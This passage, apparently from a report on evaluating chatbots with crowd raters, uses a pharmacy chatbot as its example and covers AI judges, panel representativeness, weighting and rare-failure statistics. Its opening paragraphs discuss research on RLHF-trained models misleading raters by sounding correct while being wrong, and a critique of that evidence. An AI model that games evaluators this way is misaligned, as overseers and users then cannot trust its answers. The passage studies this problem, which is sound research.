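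In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious faults in the reading task. The training software had cut the passages so short that, by an AI model's estimate, 86–88% of the examples no longer contained the information needed to answer. The model that predicted ratings never received the passage. The trained model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and could raise its score only by sounding correct. With full passages, a newer model and some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.

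The cuts don't fully explain the original result. When Chandna and colleagues put the cuts back but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, but it didn't fall as the model's score rose, as it had with the original model. They also reran only one of the three set-ups, and did so without human raters. In a reply printed in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, the original researchers say that such cuts are common in popular training software, and that they deliberately withheld the passage from the rating predictor to imitate people who have no time to check long documents.

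The criticism seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. It matters less for crowd tests, which depend on whether raters notice persuasive mistakes, whatever caused them. In the reading task, Wen and colleagues' raters had the passage and a financial incentive to be right, but they still accepted about two-thirds of the trained model's wrong answers. They had only three minutes for a passage that takes about fifteen minutes to read, so the result applies best to raters in a hurry.

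More recent studies suggest that the weakness isn't limited to these tasks. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that evaluators recognised fewer of chatbots' errors as the answers became more plausible and fluent. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants answered science questions with an AI's advice and could find out whether the advice had been right. They relied less on an assistant with a bad record, but one that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded them 61% of the time. They were answering questions rather than rating the assistant, so the figure may not apply to a crowd test, but it suggests that telling raters how they did on each gold question would help only partly.

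### Crowds compared with experts

The pharmacy chain could have pharmacists judge some of the same answers as the crowd and see how often the two groups agree. High agreement would be only limited reassurance, because people can agree on which reply is better overall while missing the same errors. *Testing the Testers* (Andrés, Fedorov and colleagues, 2025) cites a rate of 72–83% between ordinary users and experts on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare replies from two anonymous chatbots. That is well above the 50% expected if people chose between two replies at random, but it measures only agreement about overall preference.

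Hosking and colleagues' figures for authoritative texts show that an agreement rate can reveal little about how many errors raters miss. If every factual error the raters marked was real, raters and researchers agreed on about 78% of the texts, which is in the middle of the Chatbot Arena range. Yet the raters missed about nine in ten errors. The chain should therefore measure the share of dangerous answers, as judged by pharmacists, that the crowd also caught.

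The chain could also use Hosking and colleagues' method by writing the same dangerous advice in a warm version and a curt version and showing each rater one at random. If many more raters pass the warm version, their safety ratings partly measure tone. The size of the difference would also show roughly how much to distrust the 94%.

### AI judges

If raters are easily misled, an AI judge may be a useful alternative, since it costs less and doesn't get tired. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) used AI judges to measure how far chatbots shift what they present as true towards what the user seems to believe. Raters could easily miss this fault, because a rater who shares the user's mistaken belief will see nothing wrong with a reply that confirms it. Each chatbot answered 11,172 prompts about 349 claims, and two AI judges estimated how strongly each reply supported the claim.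 Testing one chatbot took under a couple of hours and usually cost a few hundred dollars. At the reply lengths in the study, one person would need roughly 250 hours just to read everything once.

AI judges can also be very consistent. Botas and colleagues asked AI judges how strongly a reply supported a claim, and then how strongly it supported the opposite claim. The two answers, given as probabilities, should have added up to 1, and on average their sum was off by only 0.03. Two separate runs on 100 claims, with new prompts each time, gave almost identical results.

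Some studies report that AI judges agree closely with people. *From Passive Response to Proactive Correction* (2026) compared an AI judge with two human raters on 100 randomly chosen items and found a kappa of 0.936 for accuracy. But it first removed the items on which the two people disagreed, which were probably the hard ones. *Through the Judge's Eyes* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) studied more subjective tasks. The researchers had a model write out reasoning for items that people had already rated, and kept only the reasoning that reached the human rating. They used it to train AI judges and to write clearer guidelines for them, and both raised the judges' agreement with people.

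Other results are much worse. *ReFACT* (2025) tested whether AI models could spot errors in scientific answers. GPT-4o had an F1 score of 0.67 when it judged answers one at a time and 0.53 when it compared two side by side. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a judge finds most of the errors and raises few false alarms. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may do better.

In *Beyond Belief* (2026), an AI judge's trust scores for 180 claims correlated at only 0.22 with human ratings of how trustworthy the claims seemed. People are the authority on what seems trustworthy to them, so the low correlation is evidence against the judge. But there were only two raters, and they used the scale quite differently. No judge could have matched such noisy ratings closely, so 0.22 probably understates how good this one is.

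AI judges also have biases. Andrés and colleagues summarise earlier research which found that some judges chose the first reply up to 75% of the time, and that some favoured text they had written. The chain can deal with the first problem by showing each pair in both orders. It should use a judge built on a different model from Tilia's to avoid the second.

Botas and colleagues found that changing the judge hardly affected the ranking of the chatbots but changed their scores considerably. On prompts that set the chatbot a task, one judge scored every chatbot 6 to 34 points higher than the other did. As with strict and lenient human raters, the choice of judge matters little for choosing between two chatbots but a good deal for showing that one meets a fixed standard.

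### Whether an AI predicts people better than a person does

Before replacing raters with an AI, a company needs some way to decide whether the AI is good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a test that compares the AI with each human rater in turn:

1. Several people and the AI rate the same items.
2. The analyst sets one person's ratings aside.
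3. For each item, the analyst checks whether the AI or the held-out person came closer to the remaining people's ratings. Each gets a score, which is the share of items on which it did at least as well as the other.
4. The AI wins if the person's score is not ahead by more than a small margin, and a statistical test shows that this is unlikely to be luck. The margin allows for the AI being cheaper.
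5. The analyst repeats this for every person. If the AI wins against at least half of them, it may replace them.

Because of the margin in step 4, an AI can pass while being slightly worse than the people it replaces. If the margin is 0.15, the person scores 0.85 and the AI scores 0.80, the AI still wins the comparison, provided there are enough items to rule out luck.

Botas and colleagues adapted this test to check their AI judges, using correlations instead of counting wins. In the first of two studies on Prolific, people read a chatbot's reply and estimated how strongly it supported a claim. The AI judges' combined ratings had a correlation of 0.72 with the other people's consensus, compared with 0.51 for a held-out person's ratings. In the second study, people read only the user's prompt and estimated what the user believed. The correlations were 0.82 for the AI judges and 0.77 for a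 held-out person, a difference that could be due to chance.

The second task was easier because Botas and colleagues had the prompts written to sound sceptical, neutral or convinced, while nobody had planned how much belief the replies would express. The first task also involved much more reading. A typical item had 340 words, which take about 82 seconds to read, but the typical rater spent 49 seconds on it. The researchers kept only the 45% of ratings in that study for which the rater had passed both attention checks, but people can pass two checks and still skim. The AI's clear lead in the first study therefore shows that it beat hurried raters, and a careful reader might have done better.

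Readers can settle among themselves what a reply seems to support, so their consensus is a sensible standard for this task. It would be a poor standard for medical advice. Suppose nine ordinary raters and an AI judge say that the reply approving ibuprofen with warfarin is safe, while one pharmacist says it is dangerous. When the analyst holds out the pharmacist, the AI matches the remaining nine and she doesn't, so the AI scores higher on that item. Her expertise lowers her score, as it does in peer prediction.

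Later versions of the test have the same limit. *AltRA-Test* (2026) tests whether a panel that mixes people and AI agrees with itself nearly as well as an all-human panel. The paper warns that the test can't detect errors the AI shares with the people, and that when people hardly agree with one another, a pass doesn't show that the ratings contain any useful information. For questions about drug interactions, the chain should run the test with a panel of pharmacists.

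### Human raters as a check on automated testing

Andrés and colleagues used paid raters to test Evalion, Coval and Cekura, three commercial products for testing voice agents (AI systems that talk to customers on the phone). Each product makes simulated calls to an agent and then grades the agent's performance. Evalion, which employs three of the study's five authors, came first on both tasks.

In the first part, raters from Prolific listened to pairs of simulated calls and compared the artificial callers on questions such as how human they sounded and how well they kept to their scenario. Ten raters judged each pair, giving 21,600 judgements across 45 test cases. Evalion scored 61, Coval 49 and Cekura 43 on a scale based on how often each product won its comparisons. Using only five of the ten raters hardly changed the scores. A crowd is a sensible choice for this task because listeners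 are good judges of whether a caller sounds human.

In the second part, ten raters listened to each of 60 calls and answered five yes-or-no questions about the agent, such as whether it had avoided repeating itself and whether it had achieved the expected outcome. The majority's answer counted as correct. The three products then graded transcripts of the same calls. Evalion's answers matched the majority's 86.7% of the time, Cekura's 75.7% and Coval's 62.7%.

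The paper says that Evalion's recall of 0.918 means that only 8% of problems go undetected. But it counts a "yes", meaning that the agent did well, as the positive result. Recall is therefore the share of *good* performances that a product recognised, and tells a client nothing about how many problems it caught. The published precision, recall and accuracy figures are detailed enough to work that out. Across the five questions and 60 calls there were 300 verdicts, and the human majority judged that the agent had failed in 41 of them:

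| Grader | Agreement with the human majority | Failures caught, out of 41 | Good results wrongly marked as failures, out of 259 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evalion | 86.7% | 22 | 21 |
| Cekura | 75.7% | 31 | 63 |
| Coval | 62.7% | 33 | 104 |
| Someone who passes everything | 86.3% | 0 | 0 |

Evalion missed 46% of the failures, not 8%, and its overall agreement was only one verdict better than if it had passed everything. Coval came last in the study's ranking but caught the most failures. On whether the agent achieved the expected outcome, it caught 12 of 13 failures, while Evalion caught 6. Coval also raised five times as many false alarms as Evalion, which would be expensive for a company that reviews thousands of routine calls. For a pharmacy chain looking for dangerous advice, a missed failure could put a customer in hospital, while a false alarm takes a few minutes of a pharmacist's time.

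The raters also scored customer satisfaction from 1 to 5, and Evalion's estimates correlated with their scores at 0.755. This is better evidence that a product can replace human raters, because listeners can reasonably judge whether a caller would be satisfied, even though they weren't the customers. The agent handled questions about loans and property closings, and the raters didn't need experience with either. If the agent had given a wrong answer about a loan in a calm and helpful voice, most raters might have passed it, and any product that caught the mistake would then have scored lower in the study.

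## Whom the raters represent

The fifth premise of the pharmacy chain's argument is that the people who took part in the test can represent the people the chain's claim is about. Raters who judge whether Tilia's replies are rude or confusing need to resemble the chain's customers, but pharmacists who check the medical advice don't. The people who put questions to Tilia also need to resemble customers, because a healthy student will ask about different medicines from a 74-year-old with a heart condition.

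### Representative of whom

A group of raters can only be representative of a specific target population, and it may represent that population well in some respects and badly in others. Sixty Polish adults from an online panel might represent Polish smartphone users fairly well, a particular chain's customers badly and Poles over 80 not at all. Readers can't check a report's claim that its raters are "representative" unless the report names the target population.

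Tilia's users are the customers who type in questions. Its answers also affect people who may never see the chatbot, such as a toddler or elderly father for whom a customer is buying medicine. The general public includes many people who will never use Tilia or be affected by it. Users and affected people can be almost entirely separate groups. The users of software that ranks job applicants are recruiters, who may love it because it saves them time, while the applicants it wrongly rejects never use it.

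Whom the raters should represent depends on the claim being tested. Users can judge whether a system is clear and pleasant, but a claim that it does no harm should be tested with raters who represent everyone it affects. The general public's view matters for questions such as whether the police should use a system at all. The EU AI Act's wording on representative data likewise refers to a system's intended purpose.

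The number of countries a network covers is weak evidence of how well its raters represent a population. Global App Testing's crowd averages about 630 evaluators per country, but a client that hired 2,000 of them and spread them evenly over all 190 countries would have only 10 or 11 in each. An even spread also wouldn't represent the world's population, because India and Iceland would count equally although India has more than 3,000 times as many people. Raters outside Germany, Poland and Portugal would tell the pharmacy chain little about its customers, even if they all lived where they claimed to.

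The chain's plan to hire 60 raters in each country makes sense if it wants three separate results. But if most of its customers are German, a pooled figure would give the Portuguese raters too much weight.

Even researchers who try hard to recruit widely can end up with few raters from most countries. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people born in 75 countries talk to 21 language models and rate the replies. At least 600 of them belonged to two samples for the UK and the US, which leaves an average of about 12 people for each other country. The researchers recruited through Prolific, whose workers outside the UK and US are concentrated in Europe and North America, so they set quotas to even out the world's regions. The participants still skewed white, Western and educated, and all of them spoke English. Kirk and colleagues matched the UK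 and US samples to simplified census data on age, ethnicity and gender, but even these samples were somewhat skewed compared with recent censuses.

### Opt-in panels and probability samples

A probability sample starts from a list that covers nearly the whole population. In the United States, survey firms often use the Postal Service's list of home addresses. They draw addresses at random and invite the residents by mail to join an online survey panel. Because the firms know each address's chance of selection, they can calculate how much chance in the selection is likely to have affected the result.

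*Monitoring Data Quality in Probability-Based Internet Panels* (Raynes and Marlar, 2026) cites extensive evidence that such panels tend to provide better data than opt-in samples. Both authors work for Gallup, a polling company. Crowd tests nearly always use opt-in samples, because testers apply for the work. People who sign up to test apps for money are probably more comfortable with technology than the average pharmacy customer.

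The client often can't see how panel members reach a particular study. In *Opt-in Online Research*, a conference talk, the pollster Langer (2026) gives the example of a "router" that asks people whether they drink beer, chew gum and are registered to vote. It sends beer drinkers to a survey about beer and gum chewers to one about gum, so the political survey gets only voters who do neither. In the same way, if a drug company is already paying for people on long-term medication, the testers left for Tilia may mostly be people who take none.

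Langer also quotes the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), which advises against claiming "representativeness" for volunteer panels and says that a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample is misleading. If the chain's report gave 94% "plus or minus 3 points", that margin would be valid only for a random sample, and none was drawn. AAPOR's code allows researchers to publish measures of precision for opt-in samples if they explain the statistical model and how they validated its assumptions.

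Pew Research Center, in *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*, describes giving the same questionnaire to 29,937 US adults in June and July 2021, about 5,000 from each of three probability panels and three opt-in sources. It weighted all six samples the same way and compared the results with government data on 28 subjects, such as health, work and family life. The opt-in samples were off by an average of 5.8 percentage points and the probability panels by 2.6. Even the best opt-in sample, off by 5.0 points, was less accurate than the worst probability panel, off by 3.0. Pew runs one of the probability panels, but all three were about equally accurate.

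Probability panels have their own bias, because many people invited by letter don't join, and nobody knows each person's chance of joining. All three panels overestimated turnout in the 2020 presidential election by 8 or 9 points, since people who join panels are also more likely to vote. The opt-in samples were within about 3 points of the actual turnout.

In Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples*, the opt-in samples' average error was 11.2 points for people aged 18 to 29 and 10.8 for Hispanic adults, but only 2.6 for people aged 65 and over. Pew attributes much of the error to "bogus respondents", who tend to say yes whatever the question. Between 6% and 9% of opt-in respondents said they had received at least three of four types of government benefit in the past year, while the true figure for US adults is 0.1%.

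Pew suspects that many of these people weren't young or Hispanic. Someone who only wants the payment may claim whatever seems most likely to qualify them for a survey. The menu of birth years also began with the most recent, so posing as a 70-year-old took more scrolling. This could be one reason the older respondents' answers were so accurate.

Impostors distort results most when the group is rare. Suppose 1% of a panel take warfarin and another 2% would claim anything to get a paid task. Two-thirds of the "warfarin patients" recruited would then be impostors. Langer cites an institute that wrote that it did not believe the results of its own opt-in survey of Orthodox Christians, in which more than a quarter of those who identified as Macedonian Orthodox were also recorded as black or Hispanic.

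A client may have no way to notice this. The polling company YouGov apologised after finding fraudulent respondents in a survey that had seemed to show young adults returning to church. These respondents were concentrated in the groups that the survey emphasised, and had shifted the key result by a few points. The Bible Society, which had commissioned the survey, said it couldn't see YouGov's detection systems and had to rely on the company's assurances. The pharmacy chain would be in much the same position with a crowd-test supplier.

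### When an unrepresentative sample is good enough

Public opinion researchers have proposed that describing a population requires a probability sample, but studying how one thing relates to another often does not. Coppock and McClellan (2019) adopt this distinction in their study of Lucid, a marketplace for survey respondents. If the chain randomly shows each rater a warm or a curt version of a reply, it learns how tone affected those raters, wherever it found them. But the share of customers who would get dangerous advice describes a population, as do most claims about compliance.

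*Representativeness and response validity across nine opt-in online samples* reports on a survey given to 13,053 people from nine opt-in sources between June 2022 and November 2023. The survey included a well-known wording experiment, in which people are more willing to spend money on "assistance to the poor" than on "welfare". The effect appeared in all nine samples, but its size differed by party, race and age only in the more representative ones.

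The researchers then weighted the samples to match the population. This recovered the average effect, even on Mechanical Turk, but not the differences between groups. A cheap sample may therefore be enough to show which version of Tilia raters prefer on average, but it is much weaker evidence that older and younger customers prefer the same one.

*Representativeness and response validity across nine opt-in online samples* reports that samples recruited with demographic quotas resembled the population more closely, even on characteristics the quotas didn't cover, but their respondents often answered less carefully or honestly. Phone use may be part of the reason, since about 70% of respondents in the two most representative samples used phones, compared with under 10% in the other samples.

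People in a hurry on their phones are poor judges of medical advice, but they may behave much like real customers. The chain could have them talk with Tilia, then have more careful raters or pharmacists judge the logs.

### What weighting can correct

Weighting makes some people count for more than others, so that the sample's make-up matches the target population's. A person's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample.

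Suppose 200 testers try Tilia and record whether they meet a failure. Half of the chain's customers are under 35, but 90% of the testers are:

| Age | Testers | Met a failure | Share of testers | Share of customers | Weight of each tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 180 | 9 (5%) | 90% | 50% | 0.56 |
| 35 and over | 20 | 6 (30%) | 10% | 50% | 5 |

Without weights, 15 of the 200 testers met a failure, which is 7.5%. With weights, the rate is

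(180 × 0.56 × 5% + 20 × 5 × 30%) / 200 = 17.5%

which is also the plain average of 5% and 30%. The unweighted figure was less than half as high because most of the testers came from the group that rarely met failures, perhaps because younger people take fewer medicines.

The correction makes the estimate less precise, because a large part of it now depends on 20 people. Statisticians express this as an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted people who would give about the same precision. The usual formula uses each tester's weight, w:

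effective sample size = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²) = 200² / (180 × 0.56² + 20 × 5²) ≈ 72

The chain paid for 200 testers but got the precision of about 72 testers. Even that figure is slightly too high, because the formula assumes that results vary equally in both groups, and here they vary more among the older testers. Calculating group by group gives a precision closer to that of 54 testers, and a 95% range for the weighted rate of about 7% to 28%.

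Weighting doesn't make the older group's own rate more certain. Six failures among 20 people are compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 52%. If the chain had recruited 100 testers from each age group and found the same two rates, the range for older customers would have been about 22% to 40%, and the overall range about 13% to 22%. The total would still have been 200 testers, so it is worth setting the quotas before recruiting.

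These ranges also assume that the testers in each age group are like a random draw from the customers of that age. If the 20 older testers are unusually healthy and good with computers, multiplying their results by five doesn't make them more typical. This may be one reason weighting failed to recover the group differences in the nine-sample study. Langer lists eight studies to support the point that such adjustments do not consistently make opt-in surveys more accurate.

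Weighting also magnifies the effect of false answers about age. Each older tester here counts nine times as much as a younger one, so a 25-year-old who claimed to be in the older group would also get nine times the weight. Pew Research Center warns that the usual adjustments assume people describe themselves accurately, and it sees little reason to expect these adjustments to work when many people don't.

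### How much groups differ over chatbots

Representation would matter less if all people reacted to chatbots in the same way. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, tested whether they do in a project called HUMAINE, with 23,404 participants in the US and the UK and 28 language models. Each participant picked a subject and sent the same messages to two anonymous models for at least three turns. They then said which model was better overall and on four narrower qualities, or declared a tie.

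Petrova and colleagues recruited raters from 22 groups: three age bands and four ethnic groups in each country, plus three political affiliations in the US and five in the UK. Their statistical model estimates each chatbot's overall skill and adjusts it up or down for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. It then averages those adjustments using each group's share of the census population, a more elaborate form of weighting.

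A chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. Among Britons, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came first overall, did better with older people. Older participants also declared more ties (12.5%) than the youngest (9.7%).

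Some of these shifts must be noise, because many of the lower-ranked chatbots were so close that they could have swapped places by chance. But the 22 groups provided similar numbers of comparisons, so chance doesn't easily explain why the shift was about twice as large for age as for ethnicity or politics. The age bands are broad, and the oldest includes both 56-year-olds and 85-year-olds.

The statistical model also adds the effects of age, ethnicity and politics separately, so it can miss preferences peculiar to a combination of them. Petrova and colleagues checked this with tie rates and found that between 7% and 50% of the variation, depending on the country and the pair of traits, came from combinations that adding the separate effects didn't explain. Some combinations had very few observations, and only 26 came from black supporters of Reform UK.

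All three researchers work for Prolific, which supplied the participants. The finding that a chatbot's rank depends on the raters' age suits a company that sells access to people by demographic group. However, the three published the data, and outside researchers have already used it.

Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, analysed the HUMAINE data together with votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). They grouped the LMArena votes by the language of the user's prompt and looked for pairs of chatbots whose order reversed between groups. For the five most disputed pairs, two different language groups drawn at random preferred opposite chatbots 42–47% of the time. The disagreement was usually between English and other languages, such as Chinese, Polish and Russian. Typical pairs reverse less often, and people who write in different languages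 may also ask for different things.

When groups disagree this much, the overall winner depends on how many raters the supplier hired from each. Suppose one version of Tilia wins 60% of votes in Germany but only 30% in Portugal. With equal numbers of raters from each country, that version loses the pooled vote by 45% to 55%. It wins only if more than two-thirds of the raters are German.

Khalaf and colleagues propose choosing a mixture of chatbots that does as well as possible for the group it serves worst. In their tests, this raised the win rate in the worst-served groups and modestly lowered it in the best-served ones. The pharmacy chain may not want to run several chatbots, but it could at least report the result for the worst-served group next to the average.

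In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate how offensive they found 4,554 social media comments in English. At least three people from each of eight world regions rated each comment. Raters in China, Brazil and Egypt gave significantly different ratings from the rest. A questionnaire about moral values showed that people within a region also differed, so a handful of raters can't represent a whole country.

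Davani and colleagues chose half of the comments because they were likely to cause disagreement, and another 40% because they mentioned a gender, religion or sexual orientation, so the comments were not typical of what people read online. Most of Tilia's replies would probably divide people less. Some of the gap between countries may also come from raters in some places avoiding the ends of the five-point scale.

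Raters could also answer that they did not understand a comment. Those in North America, Western Europe and Oceania did so about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and in China and its neighbours. Americans are unlikely to be worse at understanding English comments, so raters elsewhere may have been less willing to admit confusion, or less likely to realise they had misunderstood slang. Women and people over 50 also chose this answer slightly more often. Analysts usually discard these answers, so the groups most open about not understanding lose some influence on the results.

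On some questions, the choice of people makes much less difference. Kirk and colleagues asked PRISM participants what they wanted from an AI. Most agreed that it should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average scores between 86 and 89 out of 100. They were more divided on whether it should reflect their own values, with an average score of 54 and opinions spread widely on both sides. Kirk and colleagues also found that some conversation topics were more common in some groups, although every topic drew a diverse mix of people. This matters for free exploration, where the testers decide what to ask.

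### The choices on offer

Even a perfectly representative group can choose only among the replies it sees. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) had YouGov survey 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person picked a favourite from four replies to each of 20 everyday requests. The researchers prepared three of the replies to express different values, for example by offering a grieving person religious comfort, secular advice or something in between. The fourth was a language model's default reply.

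People's choices varied widely within every country. The researchers also had 21 language models answer the same requests. Nearly all the English replies leaned towards secular values and individual self-expression, and only 41% of people's preferences fell within the range the models covered.

The figure shows that the models offered a narrower range of values than people wanted, but not that the other 59% disliked the models' replies. It compares people's average choices on two scales of values with the lowest scores that any model reached on each, and the main analysis left out the times when people picked the default reply. If both versions of Tilia sound brisk and secular, a vote between them can't reveal that some customers would have liked something else.

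Asking one model for four replies with "diverse values" widened the range of values they expressed. The share of four-reply sets with at least one reply that leaned towards traditional values rose from 15% to 60%. Zhang, Milli and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a public collection of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English.

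Only 2,215 of those 3,603 people belong to the subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers avoid calling even these subsets "representative" because, unlike the YouGov survey, they were not also matched on education and region. Under AAPOR's advice, the word would be doubtful for the YouGov survey too, since its respondents came from a volunteer panel.

### Who is missing in every country

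Some people, most obviously those who are offline, are missing from crowd tests wherever the supplier recruits, so adding countries doesn't bring them in. Even probability panels, which can reach any household by post, interview most people online. Those that also use the telephone or another method usually do so for no more than about 5% of respondents. Someone without internet access won't use Tilia, but his daughter may ask it about his medication, and a wrong answer could harm him.

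Many people go online when they need something but would never sign up to test apps. Older people are one example. Davani and colleagues aimed for at least 15% of raters in each region to be 50 or over, because this age group uses crowd platforms less. They reached only 13% in Latin America and 10% in sub-Saharan Africa.

Language requirements exclude other people. PRISM and D3CODE both required English, which Davani and colleagues chose partly because most projects collect such ratings in English. A person in Cairo who reads English fluently has probably had more education, and more contact with Western media, than most of their neighbours, so D3CODE may understate how much countries differ. In the chain's test, raters who work in Polish can't represent Ukrainian speakers in Poland. These customers may write to Tilia in Ukrainian or in imperfect Polish, and a chatbot may be more likely to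 misread their messages.

PRISM admitted only adults, and the chain's test would leave out children too. But a 15-year-old can open a pharmacy's website and ask how many painkillers she can take. Adult testers can pose as teenagers and check the answers, but they may not think of the questions a teenager would ask. Testing with real teenagers requires their parents' consent and more safeguards than a crowd platform normally has.

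Between them, HUMAINE, PRISM, D3CODE and Community Alignment selected or balanced people by age, gender, ethnicity, politics and region, but none did so by disability. A blind customer hears Tilia's reply through a screen reader and may stop listening before a warning at the end. If the rating form doesn't work with a screen reader, no blind rater will report this problem.

The checks that suppliers use to detect AI agents could make raters less representative by excluding some disabled people. A blind person can't pass a test made of visual illusions, and someone who navigates by keyboard doesn't produce the wandering mouse movements expected of a human, so a supplier could remove either as a suspected bot. People with dementia or a learning disability may be unable to follow the instructions, though they may also be among the most likely to act on bad advice.

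Weighting can't correct for these gaps, because a group with no testers has no results to weight. The chain would have to recruit such people separately, for example through patient groups and disability organisations. It could also test Tilia with its own customers, whom no crowd supplier can provide. Staff at randomly selected shops could invite every fiftieth visitor to try it on a tablet, with help if needed. Some would refuse, and people who only shop online would be missing, but the sample would still represent the chain's customers better than an online panel would. If the chain relies on the panel alone, it should limit its claim to adults who read the language of the test and sign up for paid online work.

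## Finding rare failures and estimating how common they are

The sixth premise of the pharmacy chain's argument is that the test covered the situations that matter, including edge cases. A crowd test can prove that a failure exists, for example that Tilia can tell a customer on warfarin to take ibuprofen, with a single reproducible case. It can also support a claim that failures are rarer than some limit, such as one conversation in 1,000, but how well it does so depends on how many conversations the testers held, how the chain chose them and how many failures the testers overlooked.

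Reproducing a failure can take several tries, because a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, 20 times on each prompt with different settings. For about 7.5% of prompts, a single run gave a different safety verdict from the majority of the 20. With three runs, the figure fell to about 5%.

Suppose Tilia gives the dangerous advice in one try out of ten. The chain would need 29 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing it again, so a few failed attempts to reproduce it don't show that a tester's log is wrong. Five good answers after a repair are also weak evidence that the repair worked, since Tilia would give five good answers in a row 59% of the time without any repair.

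### How many sessions it takes to find a failure

The chance that a crowd finds a particular failure depends on the share of sessions in which it arises (p), the chance that a tester who meets it notices it (d), and the number of sessions (n). If the sessions are independent,

chance of finding the failure = 1 − (1 − p × d)ⁿ

If the failure arises in 1 of 1,000 sessions and testers notice it half the time, 1,000 sessions have a 39% chance of finding it. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 6,000 sessions. If testers noticed the failure every time, 3,000 would be enough. Paying a pharmacist to read the logs may therefore be cheaper than paying for another 3,000 sessions.

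The formula applies to one failure at a time. If Tilia had 50 different failures, each as rare and as hard to notice as this one, 1,000 sessions would find about 20 of them. The chain would receive a long list of failures, but about 30 others would remain undetected.

To estimate d, the chain could plant some dangerous replies and count how many the testers report. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, similarly recommends running a red-team test on a model known to have the fault to see how often the test finds it. She writes that AI laboratories often build such models, but almost none report the result.

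### What a clean result shows

Now suppose that testers hold 3,000 independent sessions and find no failure at all. If the true rate were 0.1%, so clean a result would have a probability of 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. At any higher rate it would be even less likely. The chain can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. Statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three:

upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3 / n

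The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A single failure in the 3,000 sessions would raise the limit to about 0.16%, so failures could still be called rare. But the limit covers only failures that testers would notice. If they notice half, finding none puts the rate of all failures below 0.2%.

Kaur applied this reasoning to eight sets of test questions for AI models, the largest with 2,100 items. AdvBench, a well-known set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough to detect common problems. A model that responds harmfully 1% of the time has a 0.5% chance of answering all 520 without a harmful response. For a model that responds harmfully 0.1% of the time, the chance is 59%.

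A clean result on AdvBench also does little to show whether the rate is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000. By Kaur's figures, a reader who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should think the higher one 44% likely after a clean result. If the test had instead produced one harmful response, that figure would be 61%.

If a failure is ten times rarer, the chain needs ten times as many sessions. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, it would need about 300,000 sessions without a failure, which is 50,000 hours of testing at ten minutes each. Measuring such a rate precisely takes even more sessions. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) calculates that random sampling would need about 10 million trials to estimate a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million.

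That paper's alternative is to sample mainly where a model tends to fail. The chain could do something similar by hand. Suppose 2% of customers' conversations involve blood thinners, and Tilia gives dangerous advice in 5% of those. Among 3,000 typical conversations, about 60 would involve blood thinners, and about three of those would contain dangerous advice. If testers instead held 300 conversations about blood thinners, they would find about 15 failures. The chain could then multiply the 5% failure rate by the 2% share to get an overall rate of 0.1% for this danger. This is the same idea as weighting groups of testers, but the chain has to learn the 2% from its real customers.

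A developer with access to the model itself can sample outputs under conditions that make failures more common and then estimate the original rate. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) used this method and found that using the same number of human labels on ordinary outputs turned up no examples of most of the studied failures. However, some estimates were far too low or far too high when the altered sampling didn't produce the same kinds of failure as the real model.

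These limits apply only to conversations like the ones in the test. Testers who try to make Tilia fail will probably see more failures than customers do, while healthy students asking about hay fever may see fewer. Kaur compared two sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. A set of attacks needn't resemble ordinary use, but finding no failures with it can't be used to estimate the failure rate in ordinary use without some reason to connect the two.

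### Sessions that aren't independent

If 100 testers ran those 3,000 sessions, 30 each, the sessions probably weren't independent. One tester might take warfarin and keep asking about it, while another asks only about cough syrup. If failures are rare and the correlation between sessions by the same tester is 0.1, then when one of a tester's sessions fails, each of that tester's other sessions has about a 10% chance of failing.

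The correction for strict raters who judge many items applies here too:

effective number of sessions = 3,000 / (1 + 29 × 0.1) ≈ 769

By the rule of three, the limit is then about 0.4% instead of 0.1%. Kaur warns that this correction is approximate and recommends a beta-binomial model, which allows each tester a different failure rate and gives a limit of about 0.22% here. With 1,000 testers holding three sessions each, even the approximate correction gives a limit of 0.12%.

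The chain can't estimate the correlation from a test that found no failures. It would have to use an estimate from earlier tests or report the limit for several plausible correlations.

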